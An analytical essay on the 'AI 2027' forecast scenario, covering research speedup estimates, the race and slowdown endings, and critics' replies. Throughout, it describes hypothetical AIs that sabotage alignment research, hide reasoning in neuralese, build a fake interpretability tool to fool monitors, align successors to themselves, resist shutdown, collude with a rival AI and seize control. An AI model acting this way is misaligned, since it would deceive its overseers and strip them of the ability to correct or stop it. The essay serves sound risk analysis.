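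The supply of computer chips limits how much AI can speed up research. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) imagine an AI that codes in a hundredth of the usual time. They estimate that this superhuman coder would speed up research only about fivefold, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and then interpret the results. For an AI that matches the best researchers at everything, they start with human researchers sped up 30 times. Each would have a thirtieth of the usual computing power per hour of thought, which they guess would cut the pace to 22% of the sped-up rate, or about seven times the normal rate. They triple this for the extra workers, multiply it by 2.5 for their skill, and roughly halve it because copies of one AI share blind spots, which gives an overall speedup of about 25 times.

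The 22% is based partly on an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose answers the authors adjusted downward. When they estimated the same multiplier by listing separate sources of speed-up, they got 417 and set it aside as too high. They present the multipliers as uncertain guesses, so the figures in the table are uncertain too.

### What a tenfold multiplier means

The multiplier covers only algorithms, meaning better ways of turning computing power into capable AI. The authors attribute about half of ordinary AI progress to algorithms and half to the growing supply of computing power, which AI researchers can't speed up much in a few months. The overall speed-up is then

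½ × m + ½ × 1

For the tenfold multiplier of June 2027, this gives 5.5, which the authors round to about five.

More computing hardware and better algorithms each multiply the AI's effective computing power, so their contributions add when measured in orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner estimates that each normally adds half an order of magnitude a year. If algorithms improved ten times faster, effective computing power would grow by 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 orders of magnitude a year instead of one, at least until researchers ran out of improvements to find. By the same calculation, Agent-4's multiplier of 50 speeds up overall progress about 25 times.

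In June, staff go to bed each night and wake up to another week's worth of progress. When a researcher suggests an idea, the AIs often reply that they tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising. Research at OpenBrain would still slow by half without its human researchers. They work longer and longer hours because they know these are the last months in which their work will matter.

By September, a single copy of Agent-4 is already a better AI researcher than any human. The company has 300,000 copies, which think about 50 times faster than people, so a year of work passes for them every week. Running them takes only a small part of the company's chips. Dean (2025) projects in *Compute Forecast* that a leading company would use 5–10% of its computing power to run its AIs and 35% for experiments.

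### How authority moves without a decision

In April 2027, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, so a backlog would build up if they checked everything themselves. Slowing Agent-3 to its reviewers' speed would defeat most of the purpose of building it, so OpenBrain has Agent-2 do much of the checking. This keeps the human workload manageable, but it means a weaker AI judges a stronger one.

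The safety team uses tricks to compensate for the difference. They ask Agent-3 to assess a plan presented as OpenBrain's, wipe its memory, and ask again with the plan presented as a competitor's. They also stage temptations, such as telling it that the employee who monitors it is on sick leave. These methods catch careless dishonesty, but Agent-3 is clever enough to guess that such tests exist.

Agent-3 also stops reasoning in words. When a model writes out its reasoning, it chooses each word or word fragment from a list of 100,000, so each choice carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits of information. Agent-3 can instead pass itself long lists of numbers, which people can't read and which may carry more than a thousand times as much. "AI 2027" calls this neuralese. Its authors expect misalignment to be much easier to notice if the first AIs to automate research still think in mostly honest English,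 and say their story would then be importantly different and more hopeful.

In September it is Agent-3's turn to monitor a stronger model, Agent-4. Agent-3 can't read Agent-4's neuralese any better than people can read Agent-3's. Copies of Agent-3 still read every line of code Agent-4 writes, but *AI 2027* estimates in its notes that using 1% of computing power for monitoring would cover only about a tenth of Agent-4's thinking. Agent-4 also knows what looks good to Agent-3.

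The executives increasingly defer to Agent-3 on strategy because of its good record on short-term decisions, where they can see the results within weeks. They have much less evidence about its advice on government relations or the race with China, where a mistake may take years to show. Agent-3 also tends to tell people what they want to hear. As with the advertising AI in Hendrycks's story, people trust it with one kind of task because it has done well at another.

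Meanwhile fewer people are in a position to object:

- In May the government requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they might leak. With so much of the work automated, it hardly misses them.
- OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but defined deployment as release outside the company. Britain therefore learns nothing about models that OpenBrain uses only internally.
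- In August the president asks whether the AIs are really on America's side. OpenBrain replies that it has tested them extensively and that they are fully obedient.

The last important step is handing cybersecurity to Agent-4, which is better at hacking than any human. OpenBrain has good reason to use AI for this job, since a copy of Agent-1 monitoring network traffic detected the Chinese theft in February. Copies of Agent-4 now watch the network for intruders, attack it to find weaknesses, and fix them. This is a sensible defence against China, but it also means that the AI most in need of supervision protects the computers people use to supervise it. In August, officials and the company had agreed to build an emergency shutdown system for datacentres, but AI 2027 doesn't explain how they would prevent Agent-4 from accessing it.

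All of this happens through ordinary management, as the company increasingly decides that an AI would do a job best. In September, its leaders still have formal authority over all these jobs and could reassign any of them if they were willing to lose speed or security.

### How Agent-4 comes to have the wrong goals

Much of the danger comes from Agent-4 having different goals from OpenBrain. OpenBrain trains its AIs on the Spec, a written document of goals and rules, and AI 2027 assumes that this training works less well with each generation. Agent-2 is mostly aligned, though it flatters people and repeats the company's official positions. Agent-3 is misaligned but not hostile, and Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned.

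The proposed cause is an imbalance in training. In the scenario described in *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), about 95% of research effort goes into making the AIs more capable and only a little into alignment. Agent-3 first learns to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. It then trains at length on difficult tasks, where strict honesty sometimes lowers its score. *AI Goals Forecast* predicts that this will distort what Agent-3 learned in several ways. It may come to interpret "honest" loosely, so that a convenient exaggeration no longer counts as a lie. It may decide that being helpful outweighs being honest. Or it may gather information and resources so often to help people that it ends up wanting them for their own sake.

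The result is an AI that tries to look good to its overseers. As training continues, Agent-3 gives fewer dishonest answers, but that would happen whether it was becoming more honest or better at lying. Agent-3 isn't plotting anything, and it even makes some attempt to align Agent-4 to the Spec. It fails for much the same reasons as the staff: it can't reliably tell success from failure, and the people in charge won't give up much performance for safety.

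Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through much heavier training, with copies of both models grading it. Where answers are hard to check, the graders can't tell honest claims from those that only appear honest, so they reward both. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid losing power. A single copy doesn't mind being shut down, because that happens all the time, but the collective does. It understands that OpenBrain wants something different, and it quietly does poor work on the small part of alignment research that might expose it or solve the problem. It plans to build the next model, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4.

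Kokotajlo supports part of this account with a real experiment. Researchers trained a small neural network to find cheese in virtual mazes, always placing the cheese near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it to the corner. It had learned a goal that fit its training but wasn't the one its makers intended. This makes it believable that Agent-4 could score well in training and still have the wrong goals. It is much weaker evidence for Agent-4's plotting, since the maze network had no knowledge of what its makers wanted and did not deceive them. Kokotajlo also gives a good counterargument, that an AI might simply learn to follow the Spec because doing so would earn high scores in training.

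The three full-time authors disagreed about which kinds of goals were likely to feature prominently in an AI like Agent-3. For the goals written in the Spec, Kokotajlo estimated a 25% chance, Larsen 5% and Lifland 40%. For goals that merely correlated with high scores in training, including a drive for power or knowledge, their estimates were 50%, 80% and 50%, respectively. An AI can have several kinds of goals, so the numbers needn't add up to 100%. Lifland told AXRP that the particular goal they chose for the story had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. According to the scenario's notes, Agent-4 might well care about people to some extent.

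Lifland said the AIs in the story are misaligned because that was the team's median view when they began, and people find it hard to change their views. This assumption does more than any other to determine how the story ends, but it has the least quantitative support. The team had a simulation for the speed of research but nothing comparable for alignment, which Lifland considers one of the hardest things to predict.

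### An inconclusive case against Agent-4

In September, Agent-3 finds that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to its workings. Noise should make an AI worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work, and that the noise interfered. Detectors trained on the internal activity of misbehaving models also go off, which suggests that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and takeover at odd times. But these detectors give false alarms, and alignment research requires Agent-4 to think about these subjects. The safety team has also trained some models to be hostile on purpose, and its methods couldn't reliably correct or detect them. OpenBrain could therefore miss a hostile AI, though this result doesn't show that it has one. AI 2027 considers it quite possible that a real company would catch nothing.

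Reasonable people could disagree about whether these warning signs show that Agent-4 is hostile. If the signs are twice as likely to appear when it is hostile as when it isn't, someone who started with a 50% estimate of hostility should now be at about 67%, and someone who started at 10% should be at about 18%. Since April, OpenBrain has taken the view that its methods seem to work and that the burden of proof is on anyone who doubts them. When no available test can settle the matter, that rule favours carrying on.

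The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor, even if it is less capable. But DeepCent is two months behind. In August its multiplier was 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June, while OpenBrain had reached 25 and did not yet have Agent-4. Judging by those dates, going back to Agent-3 would immediately erase about half of OpenBrain's lead, and DeepCent would keep catching up while OpenBrain worked on the replacement. At Agent-4's speed, two months of work produces more algorithmic progress than humans alone would make in eight years.

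In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the public learns of Agent-4. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House worries about misalignment and about how much power a private company now has. It expands its defence contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. It also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but backs down when the company's employees protest.

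The committee has formal authority to take Agent-4 out of use, but it depends on the researchers for evidence, and they are trying to understand an AI that is better at their work than they are. The worried researchers argue that years of progress are passing in weeks and that the whole project depends on an AI that may be trying to take over. Other researchers and executives answer that nobody has proved it is, and that a slowdown would give up the lead unless America sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. China had been interested in an arms control agreement in August, but its approaches to American diplomats went nowhere.

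The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which the company gives Agent-4 more safety training, monitors it more closely, and continues at almost full speed. This is attractive because it appears to address both sides' concerns. But more training could make the warning signs disappear without changing Agent-4's goals, and the committee would have no good way to tell whether the goals had changed.

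*AI 2027* has two endings, which depend on whether the committee keeps using Agent-4. In the ending its authors considered more plausible, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, which leads to an AI takeover. In the other, public pressure and the members' own fears lead to a 6–4 vote to slow down, and a small group of people keeps control of AI. Two members changing sides would reverse either vote.

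## AI 2027's race ending: government and military trust a misaligned AI

After the 6–4 vote to keep using Agent-4, OpenBrain edits the Spec and retrains the model a little. The warning signs go away, but Agent-4's goals stay the same. It behaves more carefully to avoid confirming the researchers' worries, and continues its main task of designing its successor, Agent-5.

### An AI aligns its successor to itself

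In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 now faces the problem OpenBrain faced earlier, which is how to give an AI smarter than its maker the goals its maker wants. With 300,000 copies running at 60 times human speed, it has far more research capacity than OpenBrain's ten alignment researchers and their Agent-3 helpers. Agent-4 barely needs to hide its research, because the techniques for making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 are much the same as those for making it follow the Spec. When staff ask for an explanation, Agent-4 tells them the work is too complicated for humans, which is true of some of it.

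Agent-4 isn't sure what it wants in the long run, because its drives are a jumble and it can't easily tell which of them are its real goals. It puts the question off by giving Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 by gathering power and removing threats.

To build such a successor, Agent-4 first learns how neural networks work internally (mechanistic interpretability). It starts with tiny networks, improves its methods until they work on large ones, and then rewrites much of its own network as readable but very long computer code. This understanding also helps it make the new AI smarter. Ordinary training changes a network in small steps, so it can get stuck where only a big change would help, and networks often learn clumsy tricks where an exact method exists. A designer who understood the network could replace those tricks, for example by building in a calculator.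 Agent-5 arrives in November 2027 and runs as 400,000 copies. In AI research, each copy is twice as far ahead of the best human genius as that genius is ahead of a typical OpenBrain scientist.

### The Committee gets the evidence it hopes for

OpenBrain still has its older AIs monitor Agent-5. Agent-2 does most of the monitoring, because Agent-3 and Agent-4 cost more to run than Agent-5 and it is hard to justify paying more for a weaker AI. Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side anyway. According to the notes to *AI 2027*, Agent-5 also builds a fake interpretability tool, which gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports the model's thoughts as harmless. To detect the deception, the Oversight Committee would need a test that Agent-5 had not foreseen.

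Agent-5 shows the Committee that with more autonomy it could run datacentres and power plants better, develop profitable products, lobby the government, and help the military with weapons research and untraceable cyberattacks on China. The Committee grants it autonomy in all these areas because the members had already decided that things were probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and DeepCent is only three months behind.

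In October, DeepCent is two months behind, and the argument against a pause is that America might lose its lead. By November the lead has grown, so a pause would be less risky. China's leader, who now fears misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, and most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" If a small lead and a growing lead both count as reasons to continue, competition will justify continuing whatever the size of the lead.

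### Officials come to depend on its advice

In December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5. It appears on video calls as a charismatic avatar and does the work of the best employee they have ever had, 100 times faster. Almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day, and within a few months losing it would feel like losing both their laptop and their best friend. Officials who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who accept it.

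Agent-5 uses this position gently, playing down arguments that go against its interests and brokering favours between politicians. It might already be able to stage a coup, but it waits because people could probably still cut its power. A failed coup could lose it everything, whereas a delay of a few years would lose it only a tiny fraction of the space it hopes to colonise.

*AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. They could probably still have switched Agent-5 off that month, but they were no longer willing to.

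By mid-2028 Agent-5 thinks about 200 times as fast as a person, so its copies accumulate a century of shared history in half a year. It controls all of OpenBrain's computing power. It still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. A refusal might still have some effect, but they have no grounds to refuse, because Agent-5 has completely subverted the monitoring that might have revealed a problem.

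OpenBrain then releases Agent-5 to the public, based on a safety case showing that it would always refuse malicious requests. According to the notes, this safety case is true. However, it covers only whether criminals could misuse Agent-5, not what Agent-5 would do for its own reasons.

### Each side's AI warns of the other's weapons

Agent-5 tells the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build new drones, robots and hypersonic missiles, and to prepare an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. It promises that within a few months it can deliver weapons that withstand all of this. The commanders are uncomfortable about taking humans out of the loop but go ahead. In Beijing, China's AIs make the same argument about America.

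In its notes, AI 2027 suggests three tasks the military might hand over to AI. Undersea drones would find enemy nuclear submarines, follow them, and stand ready to destroy them all at once. Agent-5 would analyse intelligence that close to a million people collect and process today. It would also take over command and control, because every wargame and simulation has shown it to be America's best strategist. Each handover makes the warnings from the other side's AI more accurate, since a country whose submarines are followed by drones does face a possible first strike, whatever its AI's motives for warning of one.

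In the short war story by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, a new technology shortens the warning time and commanders feel they must automate. In AI 2027's race ending, the AIs themselves create much of this pressure. Early in 2028, DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, recognises that Agent-5 is doing what it would do in the same position. The two have different goals, but by the time the pressure builds they have already agreed to support each other against the humans. Each government therefore relies on its own AI for protection against the other's, although the two AIs are secretly partners.

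To produce the weapons faster, both countries set up special economic zones where the government waives most regulations and AI plans production. Displaced workers move there for very high pay, and Agent-5 directs every detail of their work through phones and augmented-reality glasses. The zones make some consumer goods and weapons, but mostly they make more factories. By the end of 2028 they produce a million robots a month. Economic growth speeds up about thirtyfold over a few years, which would cut the economy's doubling time from twenty years to about seven or eight months.

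Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, is sceptical of this speed. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he compares the buildup to Willow Run, the factory where Ford was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government first asked for it. The scenario has superintelligence manage a similar conversion in one year. The pace matters because until robots can run the mines and power stations, an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity. A slower buildup would give people more time while the AI still needed them.

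### A treaty between the AIs

By 2029 both countries have swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before anyone notices them. After much AI-assisted debate, the two countries agree to end the buildup and replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, whose goal is supposed to be helping both countries flourish.

Each side installs an AI whose goal is to carry out the treaty, so the treaty doesn't depend on each side continuing to keep its word, as an ordinary one does. A side that cheats when the replacement is 30% complete has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already obeys the treaty, along with everything its opponent has. Either side could hide a datacentre, but the compliant AIs would search for it.

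The treaty works only if somebody knows the goals of the new AI, Consensus-1. International inspectors can watch America replace Agent-5 with it on every chip, but the old AIs designed Consensus-1 and wrote their own compromise into it. It serves Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, and through Agent-5 it serves Agent-4. The treaty also removes the last rival that might have had a reason to expose the plot. The slowdown ending has a Consensus-1 treaty too, but there the American AI is loyal to its human overseers.

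Life is good for a while. Most diseases become curable, poverty ends, and people who no longer work collect a luxurious basic income. Leaders and managers stay in their roles, but only as a charade. Early in 2030 the robots run out of room, and Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors. Later it keeps bioengineered, human-like creatures in something like offices, where they look at research results all day and excitedly approve of everything.

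### Why nobody stops it

By the time Agent-5 is in charge, people have learned to explain away bad behaviour by AIs. Alexander described this habit in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*). He said that ten years earlier, people would have taken an AI lying to its users as proof that misalignment was a serious problem. When AIs did lie, everyone blamed the way companies had trained them. Alexander, who says he reacts the same way, expects this to continue. Each failure will make the news and the company will train it away, until the AI makes the last mistake that anyone worries about. The scenario's quick fixes in October 2027 are an example.

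In the story, people also remember warnings of AI-enabled bioweapons, massive disinformation and stock market crashes, none of which came true. When critics complain that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases, others reply that the cases are convincing and nothing bad has happened. Meanwhile, new medicines arrive every week and the government can afford to be generous to people who lose their jobs, so anyone who wants to stop has to argue against visible benefits.

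In 2029, people trust the AI more with every week that passes without incident. Whether they should depends on how a misaligned AI would behave. Suppose someone puts the chance that the AI is misaligned at 50%, and thinks a misaligned AI would have a 5% chance of giving itself away each week. After a year without incident, their estimate should fall to about 6%. But a misaligned AI might instead wait until it was sure of winning, which is why Consensus-1 waits unusually long. In that case, a quiet year is just as likely whether or not the AI is misaligned, and the estimate should stay at 50%.

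The checks in AI 2027 aren't independent. If five independent checks each had a 50% chance of missing a misaligned AI, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time. But in the story, the Committee trusts Agent-5 partly because it had decided to trust Agent-4, officials trust Agent-5 partly because the Committee does, and the two governments trust an AI that Agent-5 helped to design. All of these decisions rest on the Committee's October 2027 judgement about Agent-4, though from outside they look like a growing number of confirmations.

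### How much persuasion the story needs

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 does ordinary office politics and lobbying extremely well. The plot is designed not to depend on an AI that can talk anybody into anything, and *AI 2027* says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. The team behind the scenario does think superhuman persuasion is probably possible. Alexander argues that the most charismatic people are rare outliers, like the fastest sprinters, and that it would be an odd coincidence if the best human were at the natural limit. But he also writes on Astral Codex Ten that the scenario wouldn't change much without superhuman persuasion.

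The early steps in AI 2027 are convincing. The Committee wants to beat China and already believes that Agent-4 is safe, so Agent-5 needs only good results and a falsified test to win its trust, and falsifying the test is an engineering problem. Officials rely on Agent-5 because its advice works. Commanders automate because they fear an enemy who is doing the same. A short summary on the AI 2027 website describes wide deployment as "what the humans wanted to do anyways".

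The later steps seem to need more than ordinary lobbying. By 2030 the AIs have captured the media and political institutions so thoroughly that people in the remaining human areas let the robots in, and even suspicious people tend to mellow after long conversations with Agent-5. Lobbyists can win over a committee that already agrees with them, but they have never silenced effective opposition on that scale. In a podcast discussion that the *AI 2027* team summarised, the forecaster Nate Silver doubted that AI could manipulate people so well, because good poker players learn not to let opponents manipulate them. Maria Konnikova, who has also played poker professionally, answered that manipulation is easier to resist in poker because players know their opponents are trying to beat them. Agent-5's users have no such warning, and much of its advice is good.

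### Could people defend themselves?

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputes the final step. He accepts the scenario's fast technological progress for the sake of argument and asks why only one side benefits. In the scenario, cancer and even ageing can be cured by 2029, yet the world's defences against disease stay roughly where they are now.

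Buterin estimates that better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light could cut airborne transmission by a factor of 4. Telling infected people immediately that they need to isolate could cut it by a factor of 3, and strengthening the immune system in the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut transmission by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5). A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so this would reduce the number to one or below and stop measles from spreading. Constant genetic monitoring of the air could also detect an unknown germ before its trigger arrived.

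Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. If good bug-finding AI is widely available, developers will find the flaws in critical software before they release it. People could also run their own AI locally, loyal to them, to warn them about manipulation. The defences needn't guarantee victory, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that was already in a comfortable position. Agent-5's preference for reliability over speed supports this up to a point, since it would at least delay an attack it might lose. But a patient AI that advises every government could use the delay to weaken the defences.

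Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that reality would probably be messier than the story's clean bioweapon attack, and says there was pressure to keep the story short and simple. Kokotajlo mainly argues that nobody would be left to build the defences. In this ending, humanity never learns to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there is no trustworthy AI to run on a politician's phone. Kokotajlo imagines that during 2028 the leading companies and their AIs buy up, partner with or squash their competitors, though the published story doesn't describe this. Nearly all new technology then comes from AIs working towards the same misaligned ends. Good defences also wouldn't be enough by themselves. France, for example, might protect its power grid from hackers, but it would still have to defeat a robot army built by the world's two largest economies.

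The AI researcher Tom Davidson objected that people could notice if the AIs neglected defensive technology. OpenBrain's employees don't want to die, so they could ask human experts for the 50 best defensive projects and be suspicious if the AI's own list left out a good one. Kokotajlo replied that the AIs could fund plenty of impressive projects and do badly only at the few that mattered, and people would never agree on whether this was sabotage or an honest difference in priorities. When another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, pressed the point, Kokotajlo conceded that the situation would be different at a company united in distrusting its AI. Davidson's test seems worth running, but by 2028 OpenBrain's leaders aren't suspicious enough to run it.

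### Would rival AIs help?

Buterin's defences require at least one strong AI that is independent of Consensus-1, so he considers it dangerous to rely on a single dominant AI, even one that its makers believe they have aligned. He wants AI capabilities to spread more widely. Kokotajlo agrees that a single dominant AI is dangerous, but he would prefer international coordination. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of each other during the intelligence explosion. But at least one of their AIs would have to be aligned, and he expects the extra work of aligning it to delay a company by more than three months.

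Open models don't provide the missing rival in the scenario because they are a year or two behind, and the intelligence explosion takes about that long. Raschka estimated a gap of about three months for December 2026, which supports Buterin's argument much better. But even a three-month gap becomes enormous if the leader starts making a year of algorithmic progress every week. The AI Futures Project has since explored closer competition in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where two American companies are a month behind OpenBrain.

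Finnveden thinks several misaligned AIs would likely cooperate, as Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 do. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't side with the humans and expose the others. People could offer it a share of future resources through courts and contracts that people already respect, while AIs plotting to break the law would have little reason to believe each other's promises. Thane Ruthenis, replying to another reader's suggestion of a similar deal, argued that humans couldn't verify or enforce one with a superintelligence, which would drop them once they stopped being useful. In the exchange with Finnveden, Davidson partly conceded, accepting that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent at making deals and that humans might not. An AI satisfied with a modest share of resources would be easier to win over than one that wanted the whole galaxy, and nobody knows which kind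 training would produce.

### Would Agent-4 wait so patiently?

Some critics accept the race ending's outcome but doubt how the scenario gets there. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, calls the race ending the only realistic one of the two. But Harms expects Agent-4 to escape its datacentres and set up contingency plans in case of a shutdown, because it would have read *AI 2027* and would know that the Committee might vote the other way. Countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia might happily host it in return for its help.

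In its notes, *AI 2027* says that an AI could escape but that this is probably not worth the risk, because people would eventually notice, while an AI that stays put gets more responsibility and designs its successor. *AI 2027* adds that escaping might be worth the risk if aligning a successor is too hard or if the race keeps the punishment for a failed escape mild. Whether the AI escapes matters for the handoff because an escape would give people something definite to react to. Harms doubts that they would react, and expects many alarms, each ambiguous enough that those in power learn to ignore them.

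Harms also thinks the AI wouldn't need a bioweapon. Once it had no rival, it could gradually replace people with more efficient tools and breed the rest into something like pets. Buterin's filters and sensors wouldn't prevent that, because there would be no attack to detect.

All these versions assume that the AI is misaligned to begin with, and the authors differ widely on this point. In the interview with Patel, Kokotajlo put the chance of catastrophe from AI at about 70%. Alexander put it at about 20%, partly because he thinks training might produce an AI that is close enough to aligned. His estimate excludes futures in which people survive under an oligarchy.

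## AI 2027's slowdown ending: an aligned AI answers to a small committee

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee votes to slow down. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending, and by that summer AI is directing factories, advising the president and steering talks with China. People hand over much of the same work as in the race ending, but here the AI is loyal, so a great deal depends on whose orders it follows.

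### Catching Agent-4 in a lie

OpenBrain doesn't shut Agent-4 down immediately, because the people who want to go faster still have a lot of influence. It first locks the shared memory through which half a million copies had been exchanging thoughts. The copies now have to message each other in English on Slack, and weaker AIs are fast enough to read every message. Agent-4 has already told many lies, and copies that can't easily coordinate have to invent new ones to cover for the old ones. The safety team uses these lies to train a better lie detector. OpenBrain had ignored its earlier detectors because they gave so many false alarms.

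The company also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which makes its team about five times as strong. The team isolates frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and asks each one the same questions about its research into how neural networks work. Every version says the work is too complicated for humans, an excuse that succeeds in the race ending. But the questioners are experts who press for details, and the versions contradict each other. The team works out that Agent-4 has mostly learned to read an AI's internals and has hidden this so that it can make the next AI loyal to itself. That finally persuades OpenBrain's leaders to shut it down.

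Police question suspects separately for the same reason. The method fails if the suspects have agreed on a detailed story beforehand, and an AI that is better at research than any human might well have prepared one.

### Starting again from a model people can read

The enlarged team explores dozens of ideas and puts the most resources into making AI think in English again, without training the thoughts to look nice. OpenBrain builds Safer-1 this way, starting from Agent-2's basic training with the neuralese removed. Software rewords Safer-1's notes as it works, to break up any code hidden in the choice of words. On large tasks, one copy makes the plan, another explains it and another carries it out. OpenBrain takes a considerable risk by using Agent-4, which is already suspected of sabotaging alignment research, to help train Safer-1. It does so because people alone are now too slow, and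 it believes it can keep Agent-4 under control.

Safer-1 is still misaligned, since its training rewards much the same behaviour as Agent-4's did. But people can generally follow its thoughts, so they would soon notice any serious plotting. They can also see exactly how it is misaligned, which they never could with Agent-4. The team tries a training method, reads the model's thoughts to see which parts of the Spec it absorbed, then adjusts the method and tries again. After many misaligned models, the team produces Safer-2, whose training rewards the right goals. The scenario's notes suggest that alignment might now get 40% of the training budget instead of 1%.

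| Model | Date | Progress multiplier | Can people read its reasoning? | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | October 2027 | 70 | No | Hostile |
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | 20 | Yes | Misaligned, but under control |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | About 70 | Yes | Aligned |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200 | Not fully, but Safer-2 can | Accepted on a safety case |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Not stated | No | Accepted on a safety case written mostly by AIs |

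Harms, the critic who expects Agent-4 to escape, approves of these precautions but warns that a team that keeps selecting for AIs that seem safe may end up with one that is good at seeming safe. If the team tried 50 training methods, only one of which worked, and each of the others had a 4% chance of producing a model whose thoughts looked fine anyway, about two of the 49 failures would pass. A method that passed would have only about a one-in-three chance of being the one that works. Still, choosing among 50 methods puts much less pressure on an AI to hide its thoughts than training the thoughts directly would. The team could also run further tests on the two or three methods that passed, if it had time.

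The repair also requires a model whose reasoning people can read and that is still good enough to do the research. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* (2025), argued that AIs which reason in words would probably never become superhuman coders, so OpenBrain would have to invent another kind of readable AI first. It relied on signs in 2025 that progress was slowing, which later progress has made outdated. But the scenario does need one model to be both readable and highly capable, and that looks harder to achieve given the UK AI Security Institute's finding that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In the story, going back to readable reasoning cuts the multiplier from 70 to 20.

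### Buying back the lead

The slowdown is possible only because the government ends the AI race inside the United States. OpenBrain spends October training a model that is worse than its September one, and DeepCent catches up. To protect the project, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the advanced AI work of OpenBrain's five closest American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's share. The other companies' leaders cooperate because they distrust OpenBrain's safety record and get a place in the merged project.

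China now expects to fall behind for good. It wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if America refuses. *AI 2027* describes several ways the two governments could check on each other:

- Spies and satellites could look for large training runs, but a country might hide one.
- Inspectors could confirm that chips are switched off. This is the most reliable check and the most expensive. Each side would probably hide a few chips, and a hidden datacentre with 5% of a country's former computing power could do research about 5% as fast. Over the years, the better smuggler would gain an advantage.
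- Tamper-resistant devices attached to the chips could report what the chips are doing. Research could then continue within agreed limits, and a small hidden datacentre would struggle to keep up with the large legal ones.
- Better lie detectors might let each side simply ask the other's officials, though politicians have little wish to see lie detectors become common.

The AIs think a scheme based on the chip devices could work if each country helped design them, supervised their installation and sent regular inspectors. But neither government wants to look weak or is sure the other couldn't cheat, so they agree on nothing in December 2027. That failure is part of why DeepCent is so close four months later, which the Americans give as their reason to hurry.

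### A safety case written by AIs

Safer-3 uses a more advanced design, similar to Agent-4's, and people can no longer fully read its reasoning. Safer-2 can read it, and people trust Safer-2 because they could read Safer-2's own reasoning. The safety case is good enough that researchers let Safer-3 design a superintelligent successor, Safer-4.

In the current web version of *AI 2027*, almost half a million copies of Safer-4 work round the clock at 40 times human speed. AIs wrote most of the safety case and the tests. The safety case looks sound, and the tests suggest that OpenBrain's methods would catch adversarial misalignment. The alignment team knows that it would discover any mistake too late to correct it. Some members beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind, so OpenBrain continues. The AIs tutor the staff, whose understanding falls further and further behind the research.

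To the people involved, the situation must feel much like November 2027 in the race ending, when the tests are also good, AIs have produced much of the evidence, and China is a few months behind. The safety case for Safer-4 would look convincing whether Safer-4 was aligned or just very good at pretending to be. The evidence is better here because people had read the thoughts of Safer-1 and Safer-2 for themselves the previous winter.

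OpenBrain plans to keep having each AI oversee the next indefinitely. If each new AI had a 95% chance of ending up with the right goals, the chance that ten in a row would do so is only about 60%. The chances might improve over time, because each aligned AI is a better alignment researcher than the last. But a flaw that people missed in Safer-2 could pass to all its successors, and they might not recognise it as a flaw.

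### What people hand over

By February 2028, OpenBrain's chief executive consults Safer-3 on most decisions, and the president consults it on foreign policy. Its 400,000 copies, running at 75 times human thinking speed, can prepare full reports in advance on the hundred questions an official is most likely to ask.

People still make the decisions at this stage. When they ask Safer-3 for a way forward, it describes three options: hold back while China races ahead, race hard and risk a war, or make a deal that gives both sides time. Safer-3 thinks more time would reduce the remaining danger of losing control of its successors. The president consults the Committee and decides to race. This is arguably the wrong decision, but it shows that the president has effective authority over strategy and that Safer-3's advice is not yet binding in practice.

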